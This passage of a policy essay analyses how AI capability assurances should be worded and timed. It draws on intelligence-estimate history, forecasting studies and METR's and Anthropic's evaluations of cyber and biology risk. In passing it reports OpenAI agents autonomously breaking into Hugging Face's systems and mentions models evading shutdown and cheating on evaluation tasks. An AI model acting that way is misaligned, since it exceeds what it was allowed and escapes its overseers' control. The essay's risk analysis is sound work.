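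Progress in hacking had already been speeding up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and a February 2026 estimate that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over the 20 months from May 2025 to the start of 2027, the slower rate gives about a sixfold increase and the faster one about a nineteenfold increase. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in hacking. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low, while the one for a hard mathematics test was almost exactly right.

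### Whether the 2025 judgment has failed

The main evidence that the NCSC's assurance failed is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered the company's systems with nobody directing them. The NCSC had written that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", which the break-in contradicts for at least some targets. AISI's simulation is further evidence, because Mythos Preview completed every stage of an attack by itself.

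In the same month as the break-in, however, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that in the company's own tests, its new models could find flaws and write parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Either Hugging Face was not hardened in this sense, or the tests understated what many agents could do together.

The main judgment cannot yet be scored. The NCSC was assessing the threat from states and criminals, and no publicly known case shows either carrying out an advanced attack without skilled people. The window also remains open for a few weeks or another year. But the reason behind the judgment no longer holds, so the judgment was not safe to plan around after July 2026. If the window closes without a known case, a score of "held" should remain provisional, because attackers hide their methods and victims often keep quiet.

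Some of the credit for a quiet outcome would also belong to Anthropic, for restricting Mythos Preview, and to the companies that used the model to repair their software. The restriction probably delayed wider access to such abilities for only a limited time. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by six to seven months, their lag in cybersecurity, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar abilities by about November 2026.

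The NCSC did correctly predict where the jump would come. In May 2025 it thought that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws.

By autumn 2026 the NCSC had published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, and had become much more alarmed. The headline of its *Cyber chief*, from November, puts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

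These warnings need scoring too. In the spring, The Record reported a warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, that AI was already enabling adversaries to find and exploit software flaws at scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November he saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Software makers were already fixing far more flaws, including more than a thousand in the core of the Linux operating system in one month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws. If the rise never comes, the November warning will look like a false alarm, even if faster repairs prevented the attacks.

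### When AI matched the virologists

In biology, some of the clearest dates have come from expert panels. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. It asked them when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030.

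The institute then worked with SecureBio, which helped create the test, to check an actual model. OpenAI's o3 had matched a team of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. An assurance based on the panel's forecast would have been wrong by more than five years.

Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the test's questions in their own areas, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their specialities. This shows that o3 could give better advice than most experts, but its advice was not necessarily reliable, since it still got more than half of the questions wrong.

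The panel's median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. After o3 had met that condition, the institute asked a panel of different people about a very similar outbreak, and the median was again 0.3%. This suggests that experts are better at naming a warning sign in advance than at raising their estimates when it appears, or that they had come to think the test mattered less. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two panels had different members.

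The first panel also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added danger. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

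### From "no" to "cannot rule it out"

Anthropic and OpenAI each withdrew an assurance about biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The company had ruled out this capability for every model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, but announced in May that it could no longer clearly do so for Claude Opus 4. It added the protections without concluding that Opus 4 had this capability.

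OpenAI's equivalent level, High, covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to this level. In July, it began treating ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. A year later, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the cheapest.

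Mixed test results made a firm answer hard for either company to defend. In November 2025, all the models that OpenAI compared did better than the median virologist on troubleshooting questions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, close to the experts' consensus score of 80%. But every model scored below the median expert's 42% when asked to correct errors in published laboratory procedures.

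An evaluator can rule out an ability only with tests that the model clearly fails. As models pass more of these tests, the assurance that they lack the ability loses its support before anyone has shown that the danger is real. This makes the companies' new position hard to judge as right or wrong, because a company that treats a model as High without saying that it has the ability has made no claim that could turn out to be false.

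The position can still be sensible under the C/L rule, because even a small chance of an epidemic justifies a fairly burdensome safeguard. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 can get in the way of legitimate users, and researchers who study dangerous viruses to develop treatments may well have the same problem.

### Novices in a laboratory

A written test can't show whether AI helps someone with no experience do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps for making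 a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety and AI training.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that were hard for novices to notice.

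The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public evidence that the alarm about biology was premature in mid-2025. It applies directly to Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had just given up its assurance, because participants could use that model without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over its design.

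However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis that combined the tasks, AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

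The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. Participants mainly had access to Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The result does not cover GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 or anything later, nor AI systems built for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It also gave participants only eight weeks, and a determined group could take longer.

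Forecasters had expected much more from AI. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

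The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it is to learn. The forecasters overestimated how much good answers from AI would help a beginner in the lab. A panel had made the opposite error about the virology test, expecting AI to take at least five years longer than it did to answer the questions well. Similarly, in hacking, AI's scores and discoveries rose faster than the known attacks.

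After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast of 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are a new assurance, based on one small trial of models that companies have since replaced. Repeating the trial with current models would provide a much better basis for that assurance.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

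Most forecasts about AI in general have predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its models' solution to one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, who had overestimated China's lag, was among the few who foresaw this. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very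 hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Todd attributes his early errors partly to being unsure whether the 2024 speedup in progress would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, which was reasonable, but the faster pace continued.

His tally is weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. Most of the forecasts were also about test scores and company revenue, which are easier to measure than danger. Forecasters who expected little effect by now on economic growth and employment were right.

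Superforecasters came last in Todd's comparison but first in predicting the laboratory trial. Both results could come from the same habit of expecting less change than others. That habit made their forecasts more accurate when the outcome depended on beginners handling cells and DNA, but less accurate when it depended on how fast models improved at tests. A forecaster's good record on one kind of threshold is therefore weak evidence that they will be accurate on another.

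Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but Todd found that discounting their forecasts entirely would have been a mistake. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. OpenAI's November 2025 prediction about hacking gave no number of months, but the company was treating its models as High within eight months.

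## How an assurance should be worded

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent, who helped supervise the estimate, had meant a 65% chance of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

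In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent was disturbed to find that people who had worked on the same sentence of an estimate had understood it differently. Their readings of the chance of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 percent. No attack came, so the estimate's Brier score would be 0.04 at 20 percent and 0.64 at 80 percent.

Ten years later, a similar phrase misled President Kennedy. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

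Kent's remedy was to assign numbers to a short list of phrases. "Probable" meant about 75%, "probably not" about 30%, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin of several points. He wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban modifiers in front of it, which would have ruled out the CIA's "remotely possible" of 1948. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted, and he gave up hope of printing the list in every NIE. The list also had no phrase for odds between 12% and 20%, a range that includes the failure rate of the nuclear assurances Miller counted, about one in seven.

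US analysts now have an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, comes from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. It has seven steps, including "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%) and "unlikely" (20–45%). Other organisations use the same words differently:

| Source | Meaning of "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | About 25% |
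| ICD 203 | 20–45% |
| British intelligence scale, used by the NCSC | About 25–35% |
| Anthropic's staff survey, February 2026 | Below 50% |
| METR, November 2025 | Not defined |

Even a defined probability word can cover too wide a range to guide a decision. Under the C/L rule, a precaution that costs 30% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at a risk of 45% but not at 20%, yet both risks count as "unlikely" under ICD 203.

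### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 also bars analysts from stating the likelihood of an event and their confidence in that judgment in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens, while confidence describes how good the grounds are for that estimate. A pollster who has studied an election closely and a passer-by who knows nothing about it might both give a candidate a 50% chance, but only the pollster has good grounds.

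*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of estimates that reasonable people could hold, and how much new information might change the estimate. Someone relying on an assurance particularly needs to know the last of these, because it shows whether to wait for another test before deciding.

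The difference mattered in 2007, when CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected reactor in Syria. Hayden had little doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts had found no other parts of such a programme, so he gave the judgment with low confidence. Bush's policy was to strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. On Iraq, by contrast, the agencies had not made clear how much their conclusion depended on what they already believed about Saddam Hussein.

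In a paper from about 2019, the National Intelligence University argued that confidence levels had confused both analysts and readers, partly because agencies defined them differently. As an example of a nonsensical judgment, it gave a low-confidence judgment that one country would "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. Yet Hayden's briefing had much the same form. His judgment makes sense if "low confidence" means he had little direct evidence, but not if it means he doubted his own probability estimate.

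A probability should already account for weak evidence, such as the OpenAI statements METR had not verified. Readers who also see "moderate confidence" might discount the estimate twice for the same weakness. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the probability and then describing the evidence in plain words, without labels such as "high" and "moderate".

### The evidence for numbers

Friedman and colleagues studied forecasts from a tournament that the US government sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In it, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts about world politics, all as percentages. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the verbal category it fell into, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

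| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven steps of ICD 203 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| Three levels, such as high, moderate and low confidence | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two levels, as when analysts write only "we judge" | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

For most forecasters, the loss from using ICD 203's phrases is tiny, roughly the difference between Brier scores of 0.153 and 0.154. The study is therefore a much better argument against "we judge" and "moderate confidence" than against a well-defined scale. Superforecasters lost far more with a scale of equal steps, mainly on their most extreme forecasts. Such a scale treats a 1% risk and a 13% risk as the same, which is a serious fault in a scale for assurances.

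The Brier score can also understate how much rounding harms a decision. Suppose the true risk is 5% and a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 12.5%, the middle of its range in ICD 203. The expected score worsens by only 0.006, but the reader would now pay for a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, twice what the risk justifies.

The tournament's questions closed an average of 76 days after each forecast, so the results may not apply to assurances that run for years. But the researchers assumed that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its range. Kent's colleagues didn't read phrases that way, so the real loss from using words is probably larger.

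Stating probabilities as numbers doesn't make people well calibrated, though. In the 2025 study of overconfidence, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official assigned 30 to 40 statements a probability of being true, for 63,130 judgments in total. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts.

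Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only about 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. Officials who answered in words were overconfident too.

A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, although 0.274 is still worse than always answering 50%.

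Friedman measured quick intuitions, and evaluators who spend weeks on an assurance should do better, but they could still borrow one of the study's methods. Friedman asked some officials a question and others its opposite, and the average answers added up to 110%. An evaluator could ask half its staff how likely a capability is to arrive within the window, and the other half how likely it is not to. If the average answers add up to more than 100%, the wording of the question has probably influenced them.

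### False precision and misuse

Many intelligence officials object that a number looks more scientific than the judgment behind it. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs, explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Some practitioners think even the seven verbal steps of the ICD 203 scale are too many. A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that analysts rarely use the scale, and proposes four broad bands instead.

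*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make decision makers reckless. The researchers asked 407 national security officials to consider proposals such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given in words or as percentages. In one group of 199, average support for the rescue was 4.5 out of 7 with percentages and 5.3 with words. Those who saw percentages were also more willing to wait for further information. Among the other 208 officials, the overall difference in support was small enough to be due to chance.

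The experiment is good evidence that using numbers doesn't encourage rash action. It gives less support for using them in assurances, because caution in the experiment meant holding back from a raid. A government that reads an assurance and decides to wait for more information may be going without a precaution while it waits.

In a second experiment, however, officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The difference was not significant among the better half of the estimators. This is compatible with the tournament results, which show how much information is lost by rounding a number that someone has already thought of. Together, the two findings suggest that evaluators should use numbers but assign the estimates to people who have practised and seen their own scores.

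In the tournament, forecasters could use about six categories on an average question before finer distinctions stopped helping, and the average superforecaster could use about 11. The proposed four bands would be easier to use, but they would discard some of what good forecasters know.

Words may still be useful for readers who dislike percentages. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood terms for probability and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about others. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood scales based on evidence of how people use these words better than the official American and British scales. Printing the percentage beside the phrase would remove most of the remaining doubt about its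 meaning.

People can misuse a number by quoting it without its conditions, but vague wording is at least as easy to misuse because its author can decide afterwards what it meant. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows how much of a record this can hide. Of 253 nuclear assessments, 54 (21%) used words such as "could", "might" or "possibly" and were too vague to score. Miller scored the other 199, of which 156 were correct. If the agencies had worded all 253 clearly, the overall success rate could have been anywhere from 62% to 83%.

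### Six rules and their costs

The errors in the nuclear, missile and AI records suggest six rules for wording an assurance.

| Rule | An error it would have reduced | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the actor and the threshold | Readers could mistake METR's limit for OpenAI for a limit on the whole industry, which Anthropic reached within five months | The evaluator has to admit that it can't speak for companies it hasn't examined |
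| Give an upper-end date beside the likely one, with a probability for each | The CIA's director and a senator judged one estimate by two different dates | Distant dates depend on weaker evidence |
| State the chance that the conditions fail | "If trends hold" left readers to guess the risk of a break | The evaluator has to put a number on what it knows least about |
| Separate the measured proxy from the danger | AI beat virologists on a written test but gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory | Readers see how much of the argument is judgement |
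| List what the evaluator did not see and what it took on trust | American scientists trusted guided visits to Dimona | A company may object or refuse access next time |
| Say what evidence would withdraw the statement | In 1947, CIA analysts explained away evidence of a large Soviet programme | Someone with something to hide learns what to conceal |

The upper-end date is the one by which the estimator would be surprised if the capability had still not arrived, such as the date by which its chance of arrival reaches 90%. Its purpose is to expose false alarms. Suppose US agencies had said in 1995 that Iran was 90% likely to be able to make a bomb by 2010. If Iran still couldn't make one in 2010, they would have had to explain why, instead of moving the estimate to a later year again. People who have to prepare for a danger also need an early date, such as the one by which the chance reaches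 10%. With all three dates labelled, Hillenkoetter could not have presented the earliest as the forecast.

Evaluators may resist putting a probability on a trend break, since breaks are by nature hard to foresee. They can start from the past. If k of the last n periods contained a break, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of one in the next period at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

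By the rule of succession, one break in twelve half-years gives an estimate of 2/14, or about 14%, for the next half-year. This estimate depends on what counts as a break and on the future resembling the past, so the evaluator should adjust it for anything known about the company's plans. Even a rough figure is more useful than leaving each reader to guess one.

The rule about withdrawal can backfire, because an AI company that knows which test result would end an assurance might avoid running that test, just as India hid what it knew satellites could see. An evaluator can reduce this problem by listing the loss of evidence, such as a company ending the evaluator's access, among the reasons for withdrawal.

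Together, the rules make an assurance longer, and many people read only the first paragraph. ICD 203 requires analysts to put their main message first, and an evaluator can do the same by opening with the actor, the threshold, the time window and the probability.

A bigger danger is that evaluators will stop making forecasts. A clear number is easy to quote when it proves wrong, and METR has already stopped giving six-month assurances like the one of November 2025. Under ICD 203, government analysts must not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, but independent evaluators have no such obligation. Readers could make forecasting less risky for evaluators by judging their statements as a series instead of judging each failure by itself.

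When evaluators have no basis for a number, they should say so, which is what Kent meant the plain word "possible" to convey. A government would then know that it can't count on having time, whereas an undefined "unlikely" may lead it to believe that it can.

### METR's conclusion rewritten

METR summarised its November 2025 assurance in two sentences, a finding of low risk if trends held and a warning that they might not.

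In the full document, METR already did much of what the rules require. It defined both dangers, chose a window that anyone could check, published its calculation, and said what it had taken on trust and how it might be wrong. Few of the intelligence estimates were as open about their weaknesses. The version below mostly moves this material into the conclusion, but also adds probabilities, later dates and grounds for withdrawal, which METR did not give. The probabilities are the present author's and are for illustration only.

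> There is about a 2% chance that, between 19 November 2025 and 19 May 2026, OpenAI will have AI, released or unreleased, that makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that can acquire and keep the resources to run without humans and evade shutdown. This does not cover other companies, misuse by people, or sabotage inside OpenAI. The 2% combines a 1% risk if past trends hold, a 15% chance that they break, and a 10% risk if they do. The chance reaches 10% by mid-2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by 2040, though the later dates are mostly judgement. The probabilities above are the author's figures. METR did not measure either danger directly. It measured success on software tasks, on which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). If trends hold, METR expects OpenAI's models to stay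 below 20 hours. It believes AI below that level is too unreliable to create either danger, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the task results. METR did not assess the model's alignment, and it relied on unverified statements from OpenAI about the model's training, its uses inside the company and the company's own evidence. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR will withdraw this assurance if an OpenAI model's time horizon exceeds 20 hours, whether cheating counts as success or failure. It will also do so if it learns of an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, if a statement from OpenAI proves false, or if OpenAI stops providing the information needed to check these points.

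This version is several times as long as the original summary, and the probabilities are its weakest part. But a reader can disagree with one of them without rejecting the rest. Someone who thinks the risk would be 30% instead of 10% if the trend broke can use the conditional-risk formula to get a total of about 5%, which could change a decision about a precaution that costs 4% of the loss.

The final paragraph would have ended the assurance, because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was within the limit if cheating counted as failure but far above it if cheating counted as success. If OpenAI had the model by late April, the grounds for withdrawal existed about three weeks before the window closed. METR published the figures more than five weeks after the window closed.

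## When an assurance should expire

People use an assurance to decide how long they can put off a precaution, so it is useful only while they would still have time to put protections in place after a warning that it was wrong. If a company needs three months to secure its models against theft, an assurance that covers only the next two months gives it no reason to wait. An assurance should therefore expire while there is still enough time to put protections in place before the danger could arrive.

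### Calculating a safe life

Suppose a capability doubles every D days. From its present level C, it reaches the threshold T after D·log₂(T/C) days. The evaluator then has to subtract the response time and the lag, which is how long the company may have had the capability before anyone outside could measure it:

safe life = D·log₂(T/C) − lag − response time

METR's November 2025 assurance gives most of the inputs: a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes, a threshold of 20 hours and a lag of 60 days. The doubling time is harder to choose because METR's estimates vary. For the period since 2023, METR found 165 days on its first set of tasks and 131 on the revised set. For the period since 2024, it found 109 and 89 days.

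| Doubling time | Life from 2h42m, before response time | Life from 5h50m, before response time | Life from 5h50m, with a 90-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 days | 417 days | 233 days | 143 days |
| 131 days | 318 days | 173 days | 83 days |
| 109 days | 255 days | 134 days | 44 days |
| 89 days | 197 days | 98 days | 8 days |

METR's six-month window lasted 181 days. Using the central estimate of 2h42m, that was short enough at any of these rates, provided nobody needed time to respond. Using the upper limit, a doubling time of 131 days and a response time of 90 days, the assurance should have expired on 10 February 2026, more than three months before the window closed. METR published the revised rates after it issued the assurance in November, so it could not have used them then, but it could have shortened the window when they came out.

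The second row also combines results from two tests, taking the horizon from the first set of tasks and the doubling time from the revised set. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the revised set than on the first. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon had increased by the same percentage, the 318 days would fall to 236.

These results are cautious in one respect, because METR thought the danger lay somewhere above 20 hours. Each doubling of the threshold adds one doubling time to the safe life, so if the danger began at 40 hours, every figure in the second row would be 131 days longer. If it began at 10 hours, every figure would be 131 days shorter, and the last would be negative, meaning that the response should already have started.

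The formula fails when a capability jumps ahead of its trend. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits jumped by the equivalent of seven months of ordinary progress. A jump of that size shortens the safe life by seven months, which would have used up all but one of the lives in the table that start from the upper limit. An end date calculated from a trend is therefore the latest date on which an assurance should expire, and the evaluator also needs grounds for ending it sooner.

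Solving the same equation for C gives one such ground. With a 131-day doubling time, a 60-day lag and a 90-day response, people have to start responding when a model's measured horizon reaches about nine hours, well before the 20-hour threshold. By METR's standard method, OpenAI's models had horizons of about six hours in February 2026 and 11.3 hours in June.

The 90-day response time is an assumption, and evaluators rarely know how long the company or government that has to act will really take. A law could provide some of that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI legislation include a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model, according to RBC's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). If the pause also covered use inside the company, evaluators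 could test each model before anyone relied on an assurance about the previous one.

### Iran's breakout time

Diplomats and inspectors have for years used an assurance that expires: Iran's breakout time, or how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Like the missile estimates measured in years from a decision, it doesn't predict whether Iran will try. But inspectors could measure what it depends on, mainly Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its working centrifuges, and analysts could recalculate it whenever those changed.

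In the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, to enrich it to no more than 3.67%, and to use only about 5,000 older centrifuges to enrich uranium at Natanz. These limits lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The Obama administration had wanted a year so that it could detect an attempt and respond to it, and in effect it negotiated the limits to provide that time.

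The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2016 | About a year | Daily access to Natanz if they asked for it |
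| February 2023 | About 12 days, according to the Pentagon official Colin Kahl | Declared uranium, but no longer the making of centrifuges |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency | The same |
| Since June 2025 | No reliable estimate | No access to the bombed enrichment sites |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its inspection intervals by similar reasoning. It aims for checks about once a month on highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, because a country could turn it into bomb parts within weeks. It aims for checks once a year on low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work before it could be used in a bomb.

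In the worst case, a country starts its breakout just after an inspection, leaving a warning time equal to the breakout time minus the interval between inspections. If breakout takes a year, monthly inspections leave 11 months to respond. If it takes 12 days, the country could finish before the next monthly visit, and even weekly visits might leave only five days. By 2023, inspectors could still confirm that Iran had not enriched its declared uranium to weapons grade, but that assurance was soon out of date.

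Other governments would have had somewhat longer, because Iran would still have had to build a weapon from the uranium. But that work is much easier to hide than a large enrichment plant. The breakout estimates also assumed that Iran would use its known sites.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025. After the war, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and the inspectors left, though they later returned to some undamaged sites. That November, the IAEA said that verification of the highly enriched uranium was long overdue, and in 2026 Reuters reported that inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites.

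If Iran can't reach the uranium or has no working centrifuges, its breakout time could now be years. If it has both the uranium and a small secret plant, its breakout time could be weeks. Without new measurements, analysts can't rule out either possibility.

### Dates and events

The breakout assurance could lapse if a scheduled inspection did not take place, or if an event, such as Iran's move to 60% enrichment, made the last estimate obsolete. Both kinds of expiry can apply to AI assurances. For AI, the relevant events include a new model, a large increase in computing power, new tools that make an existing model more useful, and an incident that shows a safeguard has failed.

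An assurance that expires after a set event, rather than on a set date, can keep pace with progress. Anthropic once required new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. A footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and a fourfold increase would take less than four months, but an assurance set to expire after six months would still last six months.

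But if an assurance expires when an event occurs, someone has to notice the event and announce it. Readers outside a company can't see a new internal model, whereas anyone can see that a date has passed. A date also forces people to look for faults that nobody has noticed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors. It then withdrew the more favourable verdict it had given in February. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of exchanges at 133 million. A rule requiring a review after any safeguard failure would not have helped while nobody knew of the failure. Dates have limits too, because Anthropic wrote its February report while the filters were off and did not notice.

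An assurance can also be written to cover models that don't exist yet. In its 2025 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic argued that its conclusion would hold for later models within a stated "scope of applicability". METR agreed and accepted that Claude Opus 4.1 fell within that scope. Defining a scope avoids repeating a long review for every minor update. However, METR's judgment about Opus 4.1 depended partly on information that Anthropic had redacted, so readers could not check whether the assurance still applied.

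The safest rule is for an assurance to expire on a fixed date, or earlier if one of the listed events occurs. People who can't see whether an event has occurred can still go by the date, and the earlier expiry protects everyone if progress is faster than expected when the date was set.

### Rules in company policies

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

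The delay itself was harmless, and a hurried test can miss what a model can do. But doubling the interval between tests from three months to six also gave models more time to improve. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six.

By May 2025, the six months meant six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which can make an old model more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also asked staff to forecast informally how much test results might improve before the next round. If they could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

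Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead published a risk report covering its models as a group every three to six months. Under the July version of the policy, the evidence can be up to 30 days old when a report is published, so it could be seven months old by the time the next report appears. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

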